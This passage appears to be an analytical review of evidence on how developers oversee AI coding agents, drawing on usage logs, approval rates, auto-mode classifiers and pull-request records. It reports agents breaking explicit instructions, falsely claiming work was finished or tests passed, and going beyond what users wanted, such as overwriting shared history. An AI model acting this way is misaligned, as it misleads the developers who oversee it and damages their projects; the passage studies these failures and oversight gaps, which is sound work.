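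The frequency of mistakes also changes what a reviewer's objections are worth. Kaufman and Murali's participants called 49% of the wrong assertions wrong, but they also called 26% of the correct ones wrong. Suppose someone with those rates reviews 100 assertions:

| Wrong assertions among the 100 | Caught | Missed | Correct ones rejected | Share of rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
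| 50 | 24.5 | 25.5 | 13.0 | 65% |
| 10 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 23.4 | 17% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 25.5 | 4% |

The catch rate is the same in every row, but with only two wrong assertions, the reviewer rejects about 25 good ones for each mistake caught. Real reviewers would probably notice that most of their objections were unfounded and object less, and so catch fewer mistakes too. Reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of a better agent's mistakes, even if fewer mistakes get through in total.

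None of these experiments shows whether people check more carefully when the code is their own, but there are good reasons to expect that they do. Developers know their own projects, and reviewers at Microsoft noticed subtler problems in files they already knew. Developers also have to deal with any mistakes they miss in their own code. One participant in the silent-defect experiment said that the tasks felt low stakes and didn't seem to deserve as much effort. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, found that people adjust how closely they supervise an agent to the importance of the task, the consequences of an action, time pressure and their trust in the agent.

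These are people's own accounts of what they do, and behaviour doesn't always match them. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly overall. Time pressure and trust could also make developers check less at work than in a laboratory, where participants have only one task. At work, a developer may have a deadline, three agents running and months of good experience with all of them.

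To settle whether developers catch their agents' mistakes, researchers would have to plant mistakes in the developers' own projects and remove any the developers missed before anyone released the code. Usage logs cover this kind of work, but they don't show how many mistakes got through.

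## What usage logs show about approvals, interruptions and corrections

A company that runs a coding agent can use its logs to count how often users approve the agent's requests, interrupt its runs and type corrections. It usually can't tell whether they read anything before approving. Much of this data comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor, which all sell coding agents and benefit when customers let the agents do more.

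### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of their sessions, while those who had reached 750 used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

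The longest turns also got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users joined. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, so the growth reflects a few ambitious tasks rather than ordinary requests.

Anthropic thinks that as users gain experience, they switch from approving each step in advance, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting partly support this. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason (32%) was to correct Claude or supply missing technical information. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watch the agent and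 interrupt it, which is also consistent with Anthropic's view.

The same figures could mean that people check less. Suppose a new user and an experienced user each give Claude Code 100 requests, and it takes ten actions on each, which is about the average in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Of each user's 1,000 actions, 300 would normally trigger a permission prompt. The new user decides on all 300 and interrupts five turns. The experienced user has auto-approve on, so decides on none, and interrupts nine turns. The experienced user is checking much less if the new user read the commands before deciding, but only slightly less if the new user clicked through them.

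The published averages also combine sessions with and without auto-approve. The people who interrupt more may therefore not be the ones who stopped approving.

An interruption rate does not measure how much a developer watches. A developer who watches every turn and stops 9% of them has the same rate as one who watches half the turns and stops 18% of those. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that Claude Code's default settings at the time steered new users towards approving each action.

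The experienced users were also unusual. The comparison includes only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who tried the agent and gave up never reached the experienced group.

Heavy users often have more than one agent to watch. Cursor reports that 86.6% of its most engaged group started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the top tenth. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a 2026 study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues at OpenAI, found that more than 10% of Codex users run at least three agents at once at some point each week. Nobody can closely follow three agents at once, but a developer can still read each result afterwards.

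On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, a human was involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. This is another hint that people check less on long jobs. Claude classified the actions and sometimes marked a human as involved when none was, so both figures are upper limits.

Fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean less supervision, however, because a better agent gives people less reason to interrupt. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. *Wink* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it reports an A/B test at a company where thousands of developers use an agent. An automatic system that steered the agent back when it misbehaved significantly reduced how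 often engineers had to intervene.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company says that a rate this high suggests many users approve prompts by reflex. That may be true, but the rate alone isn't enough to show it, because most of what an agent asks to do is harmless. If one prompt in 100 should be refused, a user who judged every prompt correctly would still approve 99% of them.

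The table shows four invented reviewers, each of whom sees 1,000 prompts. Ten of the prompts deserve refusal.

| Reviewer | Bad commands refused | Harmless commands refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| Catches everything but is overcautious | 10 | 20 | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses only harmless commands | 0 | 30 | 97% | 0% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

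Two of the reviewers approve 97% of commands, but one catches every bad command while the other catches none. The third reviewer is more realistic than it seems, because people refuse commands that are slow, that do the job differently from how they would have done it, or that arrive just as they think of something else to ask for.

An automated reviewer's approval rate is a useful comparison because its attention doesn't lapse. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed permission. The reviewer approved 713 of them, or 99%, compared with the 97% that Claude Code's users approve. The two products ask about different actions, and OpenAI's reviewer is imperfect. In a test, it stopped about 90% of the cases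 where an agent overstepped its instructions. Still, its approval rate indicates that even a reviewer who pays attention to every request would approve roughly 97% of them.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier approval rate of 93%. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, refusals fell from 7% of prompts to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

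Inattention would show more clearly in how long people spend on each prompt, which Anthropic hasn't published, or in how they respond to planted commands. The 13.6% catch rate among Anthropic's paid testers is therefore much more worrying than the 97%, even though the testers worked in an artificial setting.

The approval rate also leaves out every action that runs without a prompt. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules are broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, though it isn't clear whether those are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. A rule that allows Python would let the agent in the billing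 example run its refund formula on the live customer database without a prompt.

Unlike the approval rate, these settings show that developers check only a small share of the agent's actions. OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff, a sizable minority of whom allowed every command beginning with "python".

More Cursor users are skipping a similar step for code. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the share working without a manual step between the agent's edit and the commit rose from about 10% to about 40% in 2026. These developers can skip the "accept" button and still read the whole diff before opening a pull request, so the newsletter goes too far in describing them as no longer personally checking the code. But when they skip that step, Cursor's telemetry loses one of the few signs that someone looked at the code.

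### People check plans more than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans are easier to read than commands, and developers who ask for a plan have chosen to review it. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a different version, so the 39% doesn't measure the share of plans with mistakes.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in logs from open-source developers. Submitting a finished plan made up only 0.1% of the agents' actions, but it was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. Some of these interruptions may be rejected plans. The logs contain fewer than 3,000 plan submissions in almost 18,000 sessions, so most sessions didn't include this check.

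Anthropic's study of expertise suggests why plans get more attention. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the important decisions in each session and labeled who had made them. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. In the billing task, the user would typically decide that customers get money back for unused days, and Claude would decide how the code counts those days, which is where the 30-day-month mistake falls.

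The model also rated how well each user seemed to know the subject of the task, so an accountant who can't program may be rated an expert when building an accounting tool.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's actions per prompt | about 5 | about 12 |
| Claude's output per prompt | about 600 words | about 3,200 words |
| Sessions with verified success | 15% | about twice as many |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% |
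| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% |

Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, so the differences in success aren't just due to experts choosing different tasks. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate users, and someone with a working knowledge of the subject steers the agent nearly as successfully as an expert.

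Experts also give themselves more to check. At 240 words a minute, 600 words take two and a half minutes to read and 3,200 take more than 13. The study doesn't show whether experts spend that time reading.

Its results are weaker evidence about checking than about steering. The model's expertise ratings took into account what users asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so people who supervise actively were more likely to be rated as experts. Verified success required a sign such as passing tests, a commit or the user's explicit approval, but code with an unnoticed defect can pass tests, be committed and be approved.

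### Handing approvals to a classifier

Anthropic and OpenAI both responded to the approval problem by having an AI model make most of the decisions. OpenAI released its reviewer in April 2026 and says that Codex sessions using it stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often. Anthropic introduced its version as a preview on March 24 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), made it available to all users on July 10, and made it the default on three plans five weeks later.

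To justify the change of default, Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged for review by its safety systems and came from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session on how much harm Claude had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Claude did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

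These percentages can't show how often harm occurs in all sessions, because they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and exactly 63 of each contained serious harm:

| Invented figures | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm | 63 | 63 |
| Sessions flagged for review | 1,000 | 2,625 |
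| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Here both modes are equally dangerous, but the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, perhaps because those sessions run longer and contain more unusual actions. The bias could also be in the opposite direction and hide some of auto mode's advantage. Anthropic would have to publish the number of sessions behind each percentage to settle this.

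Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a live payment system, where mistakes do more damage, had a good reason to keep approving commands by hand. Randomly assigning users to the two modes would have removed this difference between the groups. Using a model as the grader adds a subtler problem, because it had to judge whether the user had asked for an action, and the auto mode classifier makes the same kind of judgement. If both models tend to read too much into vague requests, the grader will miss some of the harm that the classifier let through.

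Anthropic had already found that weakness in an earlier version of the classifier. The company tested that version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

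The same test included 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, and the classifier blocked 0.4% of them. The classifier therefore doesn't achieve its catch rate by blocking everything, a possibility that the tester study's published results didn't rule out.

Some of the 52 actions were in the test because an employee had refused them. Attentive people do catch things the classifier misses, and Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. But auto mode is a clear improvement for the quarter of sessions that would otherwise start with no check. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that it is better than constant requests for approval but points out that it still lets some dangerous commands through.

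Auto mode leaves developers with fewer actions to approve, but it may also give them more code to review. Anthropic says its business-plan users who adopted the mode produce about 25% more pull requests. These users chose to adopt it, so the mode may not have caused the whole increase.

### How often people correct the agent

The company studies rely on data that outsiders can't examine, but Stanford University's SWE-chat dataset is public. Its sessions come from open-source developers who installed Entire.io, a tool that saves their conversations with coding agents and links them to the resulting commits. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and more than 700 projects. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

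Baumann and colleagues counted two kinds of correction. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In 45.7% of turns, they waited for it to finish and then objected, which the researchers call pushback. Users did one or the other after about half of their prompts. Both rates stayed fairly steady from January to September.

This is good evidence that these developers pay attention to what the agent gives them. It doesn't mean that half of the agent's work was wrong, because pushback includes changing the requirements partway through. A developer who asks for refunds as account credit and then decides they should be sent to the customer's card has pushed back, even though the agent did nothing wrong. The labels are also imprecise, since the AI model that assigned them disagreed with human judges in 21 of 100 test cases on whether a message was pushback at all.

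Pushback also shows little about how developers found the problem. One developer may read the diff closely and object to a single line, while another opens the program, sees an error message and reports that it doesn't work. Each is counted as one instance of pushback. These counts leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, such as a bug that gives a customer $31 back instead of $32.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* examined such corrections more closely, using an earlier release of SWE-chat and a larger collection of public session logs. In 20,574 sessions, an AI model found 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. In 38% of them the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, typically by saying that something was finished or working when it wasn't. About 90% of the episodes made extra work for the developer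 or reduced their trust without damaging the project, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse.

The paper reports that when the logs show how a problem ended, the agent fixed it after the developer objected in 91% of cases. This result follows largely from the method, because the researchers counted a problem only if the developer objected to it. They didn't count mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained, so the figure doesn't show that agents seldom correct themselves. They also didn't count problems that a developer repaired by hand without objecting. For 91% of all episodes, the logs don't show how the problem ended, so the first figure covers only the remaining 9%.

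The number of such problems per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, probably because agents improved. Violations of instructions and false reports made up a growing share of the remaining problems.

### Whether agents or people stop the work

Anthropic found that Claude Code pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues at Stanford limited their comparison to Claude Code and found that people interrupt it more often than it asks for clarification.

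| | Anthropic | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Users | All interactive Claude Code users | Open-source developers who share their logs |
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile turn | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% to 9%, rising with experience | 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on who writes the code |
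| Turns in which Claude asks for clarification | More than users interrupt on complex tasks | 3.0% to 3.2% |

The two sources roughly agree on interruptions, with SWE-chat's users interrupting about as often as Anthropic's beginners. They differ mainly on how often the agent asks. Baumann and colleagues call this difference surprising but don't explain it.

One likely cause is that the two counted different things. SWE-chat's example of an agent's question comes from a Claude Code function that shows the user a set of options. A count of that function would miss ordinary written questions at the end of an agent's turn. Anthropic used a broader idea of stopping for the user. It had Claude read the sessions and describe why it stopped, and the reasons included offering a choice between approaches (35%) and asking for missing passwords or access (12%). The models, the tasks and Claude Code also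 changed between the two periods.

The disagreement matters because a developer can watch an agent less closely if it asks questions at the right moments. If it rarely asks, its wrong guesses go into the code unless the developer notices them. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the more reassuring answer, though it also cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Neither study measured how often the agent should have asked.

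### How much agent code people keep

SWE-chat also shows what happens to the code after the conversation, because Entire.io links each session to a commit. Of the lines the agents wrote, 59% survived into a commit. People deleted about 30% before committing, and an agent or a person rewrote most of the rest.

Developers throw away three in ten of the agent's lines, which suggests that they don't accept everything. But this is a loose measure of checking, because people also delete code when they change their minds or when the program crashes. The true share of lines that survive is probably lower, because sessions that developers abandon completely may never enter the dataset. Baumann and colleagues could trace lines to commits unambiguously in only 48% of sessions.

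In the April version of SWE-chat, 44% of agent code survived. The increase to 59% could mean that agents improved or that developers became less selective, but the dataset also more than tripled and added many new projects and agents. The researchers define vibe coding as sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines. Developers kept 65% of the agent's code in those sessions and 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. The researchers note that the agent's work may have been better in the vibe coding sessions, or that developers may have checked it less carefully.

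Vibe coding, in which the agent writes all the code, grew from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Vibe coders pushed back about as often as other users. In 37% of vibe coding sessions, an AI model classified the user as someone who gives precise technical corrections. These developers may therefore still supervise the agent closely, at least through the conversation.

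More security problems reached the commits in these sessions, however. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns associated with security weaknesses, on each project before and after every commit:

| Who wrote the committed code | New security findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| Person only | 0.12 |
| Person and agent | 0.15 |
| Agent (vibe coding) | 0.47 |
| All commits | 0.13 |

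A finding is a warning, and many turn out to be harmless. A third of the findings come from one rule, which flags automated workflows that refer to outside code by a version label. Whoever controls that code could later attach the label to something malicious. That risk is real, but much less direct than the risk from a flaw that lets an attacker read the customer database.

The bottom row also suggests a problem with the comparison. If the overall rate of 0.13 is an average across all the lines, vibe coding must have supplied only a few percent of them, even though it accounts for 41% of sessions. The commits without agent code must then be far larger. They may include generated files or copied libraries, which add thousands of lines that nobody typed and would lower the rate of findings per line. The gap between 0.47 and 0.12 could therefore overstate how much safer people's own code is.

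Even an accurate gap would depend on both how many weaknesses the agent creates and how many the developer removes before committing. If agents introduce four times as many weaknesses as people do, developers who check both kinds of code equally well will still commit four times as many in agent-written code. Some of these weaknesses may also have been removed later, after a colleague or an automated scanner examined the pull request.

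## What pull request and company records show about review

SWE-chat follows agents' code only as far as the commit. A colleague or an AI reviewer may still catch a mistake at the pull request. For open-source projects, GitHub publicly records who opened the pull request, who commented on it or approved it, which automated checks ran and when someone merged it. Companies keep similar records. Because nobody has to agree to take part, researchers can study far more developers through these records than through surveys or experiments.

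### What a record leaves out

A reviewer can approve a pull request without opening the diff. Careful reading goes unrecorded unless the reader comments or approves, as does any review done before the pull request exists. With agents, this earlier review may be the main one, because the developer who assigned the task can read the diff in their own editor first.

The time between opening and merging a pull request is just as hard to interpret. Suppose two developers each have an agent build the refund feature. One spends 40 minutes reading the diff and having the agent correct it, then opens a pull request and merges it a minute later. The other opens a pull request as soon as the agent finishes and merges it unread after 90 minutes. Neither record contains a review, and the times wrongly suggest that the second developer was more careful.

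Reverts, which undo merged changes, show that some mistakes got through. But teams often fix a mistake with another change instead, and they don't revert mistakes they haven't noticed.

### What Faros found inside companies

The most widely quoted company figures come from Faros, which sells software for measuring and managing engineering work. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses two years of telemetry from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, analysed in March 2026. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters when the fewest developers used AI tools with the two quarters when the most did.

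| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use | Multiple of the starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Median time in review | +441.5% | 5.4 |
| Average time in review | +199.6% | 3.0 |
| Median wait for a first review | +156.6% | 2.6 |
| Pull requests merged with no review by a person or an AI | +31.3% | 1.3 |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% | 1.5 |
| Review comments per pull request | +25% | 1.25 |
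| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% | 3.4 |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% | 1.6 |

Other writers sometimes misquote these figures. Osmani quotes the largest ones correctly but says that defects per developer rose "from 9% to 54%". Faros reported those percentages as increases, in separate studies in 2025 and 2026, so neither is a defect rate.

The time in review comes from work-tracking systems such as Jira, where a task stays in a stage such as "in review" until someone moves it on. If a task enters that stage at 5 p.m. and a colleague reads the code for ten minutes at 10 the next morning, the system records about 17 hours. Faros believes the increase shows reviewers working harder on code that wasn't ready. A longer queue is at least as likely an explanation, because the number of pull requests each developer handled per day rose by 67%.

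The number of comments gives a better hint about the depth of review. Comments per pull request rose by 25% while pull requests got 51% larger, so there were about 17% fewer comments per line. AI reviewers wrote some of those comments, and they reviewed a quarter of pull requests in this dataset, up from none in Faros's previous one, so people's own comments per line have probably fallen further.

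The 31% rise in merges without review means little without the starting share, which Faros doesn't give. It is also unclear whether the share or the number rose by 31%, which matters because developers were merging 16% more pull requests overall.

| Share merged without review at first (invented) | Later share, if the share rose 31.3% | Later share, if the number rose 31.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
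| 10% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| 40% | 52.5% | 45.2% |

Almost every change in the top row still gets a review, while about half of those in the bottom row get none. Osmani attributes the rise to reviewers who couldn't keep up with the volume. That may be right, but a team that deliberately stopped reviewing changes to its documentation would show the same increase.

The two incident figures are hard to reconcile. If incidents per pull request rose 243% and monthly incidents rose only 58%, the teams must have merged fewer than half as many pull requests as before, yet Faros reports that each developer merged more. In a team of constant size, 58% more incidents and 16% more pull requests would mean only about 36% more incidents per pull request. The figures may come from different sets of companies, or a few teams with enormous percentage changes may have pulled up the average.

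Nobody randomly assigned teams to use more AI. AI use grew over the two years, so a team's quarters of low use mostly came before its quarters of high use, and other changes over that time, such as layoffs, new products or better incident reporting, could have affected the results. Faros published only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so it left out any that stayed flat. It also recommends that companies buy or build the kind of controls it sells. The telemetry is good evidence that pull requests now spend longer in review at many of its customers, but weak evidence that AI caused this or that people read less carefully.

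### How often people review agents' pull requests

Researchers can study agents' pull requests separately in public GitHub projects. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 of them in projects with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like. They also compared agents' and people's pull requests in projects that had both.

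| | Agents, all projects | Agents, projects with both | People, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Review by AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Review involving a person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

How often people review a pull request seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent wrote the code. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, people took part in reviewing about 30% of each kind. The other projects bring the overall figure for agents' pull requests down to 15.9%, since 74% of those in the other projects had no recorded review. Some of these projects may have only one active developer, who has no colleague to ask for a review.

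Human review of agents' pull requests also became more common quickly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collected the pull request histories of 2,860 public projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, people merged over half of agents' pull requests without any recorded human review. By February that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for people's own pull requests.

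This is encouraging, but the count includes pull requests where the only person who commented was the one who had started the agent. Agarwal and colleagues also identified who took part in each review. The averages below weight every project equally and cover the whole period, so they show more pull requests going unreviewed than the latest monthly figures do.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
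|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's depends on how one counts the developer who started the agent. If the agent counts as the author, that developer is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' pull requests get independent review, compared with 48% of people's. If the agent counts as a tool, the developer is checking their own work, and the figure for agents drops to 25.4%. Both views have some merit, because the developer didn't write the code and may well notice a bug in it, but did write the request and so is unlikely to notice that the request itself was wrong.

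Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Yu and colleagues, which found, by contrast, that individual reviewers approved more of agents' code over time and commented on it less. Both results could be true, because a project can start reviewing more of its agents' work while each reviewer looks at it less closely.

Projects that skipped some reviews merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without human review, compared with 41% of changes that reorganised code and 25% of bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the share was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. Agarwal and colleagues think projects consider changes to tests less risky. A bad test can't break the program directly, but it can hide a defect.

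### Core developers and occasional contributors

How strictly people check agents' work also depends on their role in the project. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) studied 9,427 agent pull requests from 1,391 public projects, with data up to August 2025. They compared 390 core developers, who had written and reviewed the most pull requests in their projects, with 1,311 occasional contributors.

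| | Core developers | Occasional contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pull requests merged | 72.8% | 72.3% |
| Merged after the developer added changes of their own | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Merged with all automated checks passing | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Merged with no automated checks run | 11.2% | 19.1% |

Core developers and occasional contributors merged almost the same share of agents' work, but core developers tested it more and tended to leave more review comments. Part of the gap may come from the tasks, because core developers used agents more for documentation and tests, while occasional contributors used them evenly for documentation, tests, bug fixes and new features.

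Even when core developers merged these pull requests, every check had passed only about half the time. In one case, an occasional contributor repeatedly told Copilot that the checks were failing. Copilot at one point replied, incorrectly, that all the tests now passed, and the contributor eventually merged the change with two checks still failing.

Few of these pull requests show much evidence that a second person checked the work. Of the 6,819 that people merged, only 1,501 (22%) had any review comments. In 93% of these merged pull requests, the developer who merged the change had also given the agent the task, though a colleague may still have looked at it before the merge.

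### How quickly people merge agents' work and how much they discuss it

People merge agents' pull requests faster than each other's, but the relative gap has narrowed. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the median agent pull request took about 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026. For people's pull requests, the median rose from about five hours to eight. Osmani cites a separate study of 33,707 agent pull requests in which about 28% merged almost instantly. Nobody can review a sizeable change on GitHub that fast, so a developer who merged one either read it beforehand or didn't read it.

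Agents' pull requests also attract less discussion. Half of them (50.2%) received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's pull requests. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since people's pull requests were more likely to receive over 20 comments per thousand changed lines (34.5% against 27.8%).

Duma and colleagues found that in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 26% of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of their comments on other people's work. Apart from those instructions and commands to other automated tools, people left about 43 comments per 100 agent pull requests and 74 per 100 human ones. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me).

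The instructions should still count as some evidence of checking, though. A developer who tells Copilot to round the refund to the nearest cent has probably read the code or tried it. When people do discuss AI-generated code, the discussion takes slightly longer to settle. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) puts the increase in review rounds at 11.8%. So agents' pull requests are more likely to pass without comment, but the ones that reviewers question seem to need more work.

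### Duplicated code and polite reviewers

Some mistakes are hard to see in a diff, however long someone looks. Suppose the billing project already has a function that returns the number of days in a month, and the agent writes a second one. The new function works, and the diff doesn't show the old one. If a developer later fixes a leap-year bug in one, the other will still have it.

In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of duplication in 617 pull requests from crewAI, an open-source Python project. They used an AI model to turn each function into a list of numbers that represents what it does, then compared every new function with every existing one. A pull request's score was the similarity of its closest match, with 1 meaning that the model represented the two functions identically. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.287, which was 1.87 times the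 average of 0.153 for people's.

The score measures only how similar the closest match is, so the result doesn't mean agents duplicated 87% more code. The paper also doesn't explain how it scored pull requests that added no functions. If they counted as zero, part of the gap may exist only because agents add functions more often. Results from one project also can't establish how agents behave in general.

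The researchers also used a program to detect emotions in review comments from a wider set of 3,858 Python pull requests. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while those on people's work more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. *More Code, Less Reuse* concludes that plausible-looking code may make reviewers less careful.

The study didn't test that explanation or check whether reviewers noticed the duplicated functions. People may instead see no point in getting angry at a machine. The emotion detector was trained on general English, so it may also misclassify technical remarks.

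Reviewers can make up for an agent's lack of context about a project by pointing it to existing code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that reviewers pointed to code outside the change more often in larger projects, for both agents' and people's pull requests. It found only weak evidence that the increase was steeper for agents.

### How developers respond to AI reviewers

AI tools now write many of the comments in code review. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 review comments by three of these tools in 341 large Python projects, using data collected in early 2026.

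| AI reviewer | Comments | Marked as resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

"Resolved" means that someone closed the discussion thread on GitHub, which a developer can do after fixing the problem or deciding to ignore it. The tools also comment on different things. Almost nine in ten of the resolved comments by Cursor and Codex concerned missing or incorrect functionality, while many of Copilot's concerned documentation or other ways to write the code. The table therefore doesn't show which tool gives the best advice.

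Developers sometimes accept a review comment without marking it resolved. The researchers read 470 discussions of unresolved comments, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted the advice. In 112 the developer explained that the code was like that on purpose, and in 67 the AI reviewer was wrong. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments (7%) got a reply, and the record doesn't show whether anyone read the rest.

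Comments with a ready-made code change were the most likely to be resolved, and long, complicated comments were less likely. Developers may find concrete suggestions more useful, or they may accept them because it takes only a click. A high resolution rate is therefore weak evidence of careful checking. Even a developer who considers every comment properly may look only at the lines the AI reviewer flagged.

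### Agent work that the records miss

All the GitHub comparisons depend on telling agents' work from people's. Researchers look for traces such as a branch name that starts with "copilot/" or a line in the commit that credits Claude. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) warns that these traces are incomplete. Some agents don't sign their commits, and some developers tell them not to. In more than 40% of the projects with signs of agent use, none of those signs were in the commits.

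Researchers count an agent's pull requests as human when nothing marks them as the agent's work. This probably makes agents' and people's pull requests look more alike than they are, including in how much review they get.

The traces also overrepresent some agents. Claude Code was the most widely adopted agent in the data that Robbes and colleagues collected in October 2025, but its normal workflow didn't include pull requests until the end of September. Studies that used earlier data therefore mostly describe other agents.

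Merge rates also depend on whether the work is revised before or after the pull request is opened. By October 2025, people had merged 86.6% of Codex's pull requests and 63.2% of Copilot's. Codex users typically revise the work in private before opening a pull request, whereas Copilot opens a draft and revises it in public. Excluding drafts, Copilot's rate was 93.1%. Merge rates would therefore suggest that people review Copilot's work more strictly than Codex's if drafts are counted, and less strictly if they aren't.

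At the companies that use Faros, agents opened fewer than 1% of pull requests. Developers used agents such as Claude Code to write code, then opened the pull requests themselves. Faros can therefore compare periods of low and high AI use, but its published figures don't show whether colleagues review an agent's code differently from a person's.

On GitHub, agents' pull requests merge faster than people's, while at Faros's customers, review takes longer as AI use grows. These findings seem to disagree partly because the GitHub studies compare two kinds of pull request in the same month, while Faros compares all pull requests at different times. People's pull requests on GitHub also took longer to merge by early 2026, which is consistent with reviewers having more to review.

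Public projects are an imperfect guide to companies for other reasons too. Robbes and colleagues point out that agents are expensive, so volunteers who pay for their own subscriptions may use them less than developers whose employers pay. Companies can also require a colleague's approval for every change, which raises the share of changes recorded as reviewed but doesn't ensure that anyone reads the code.

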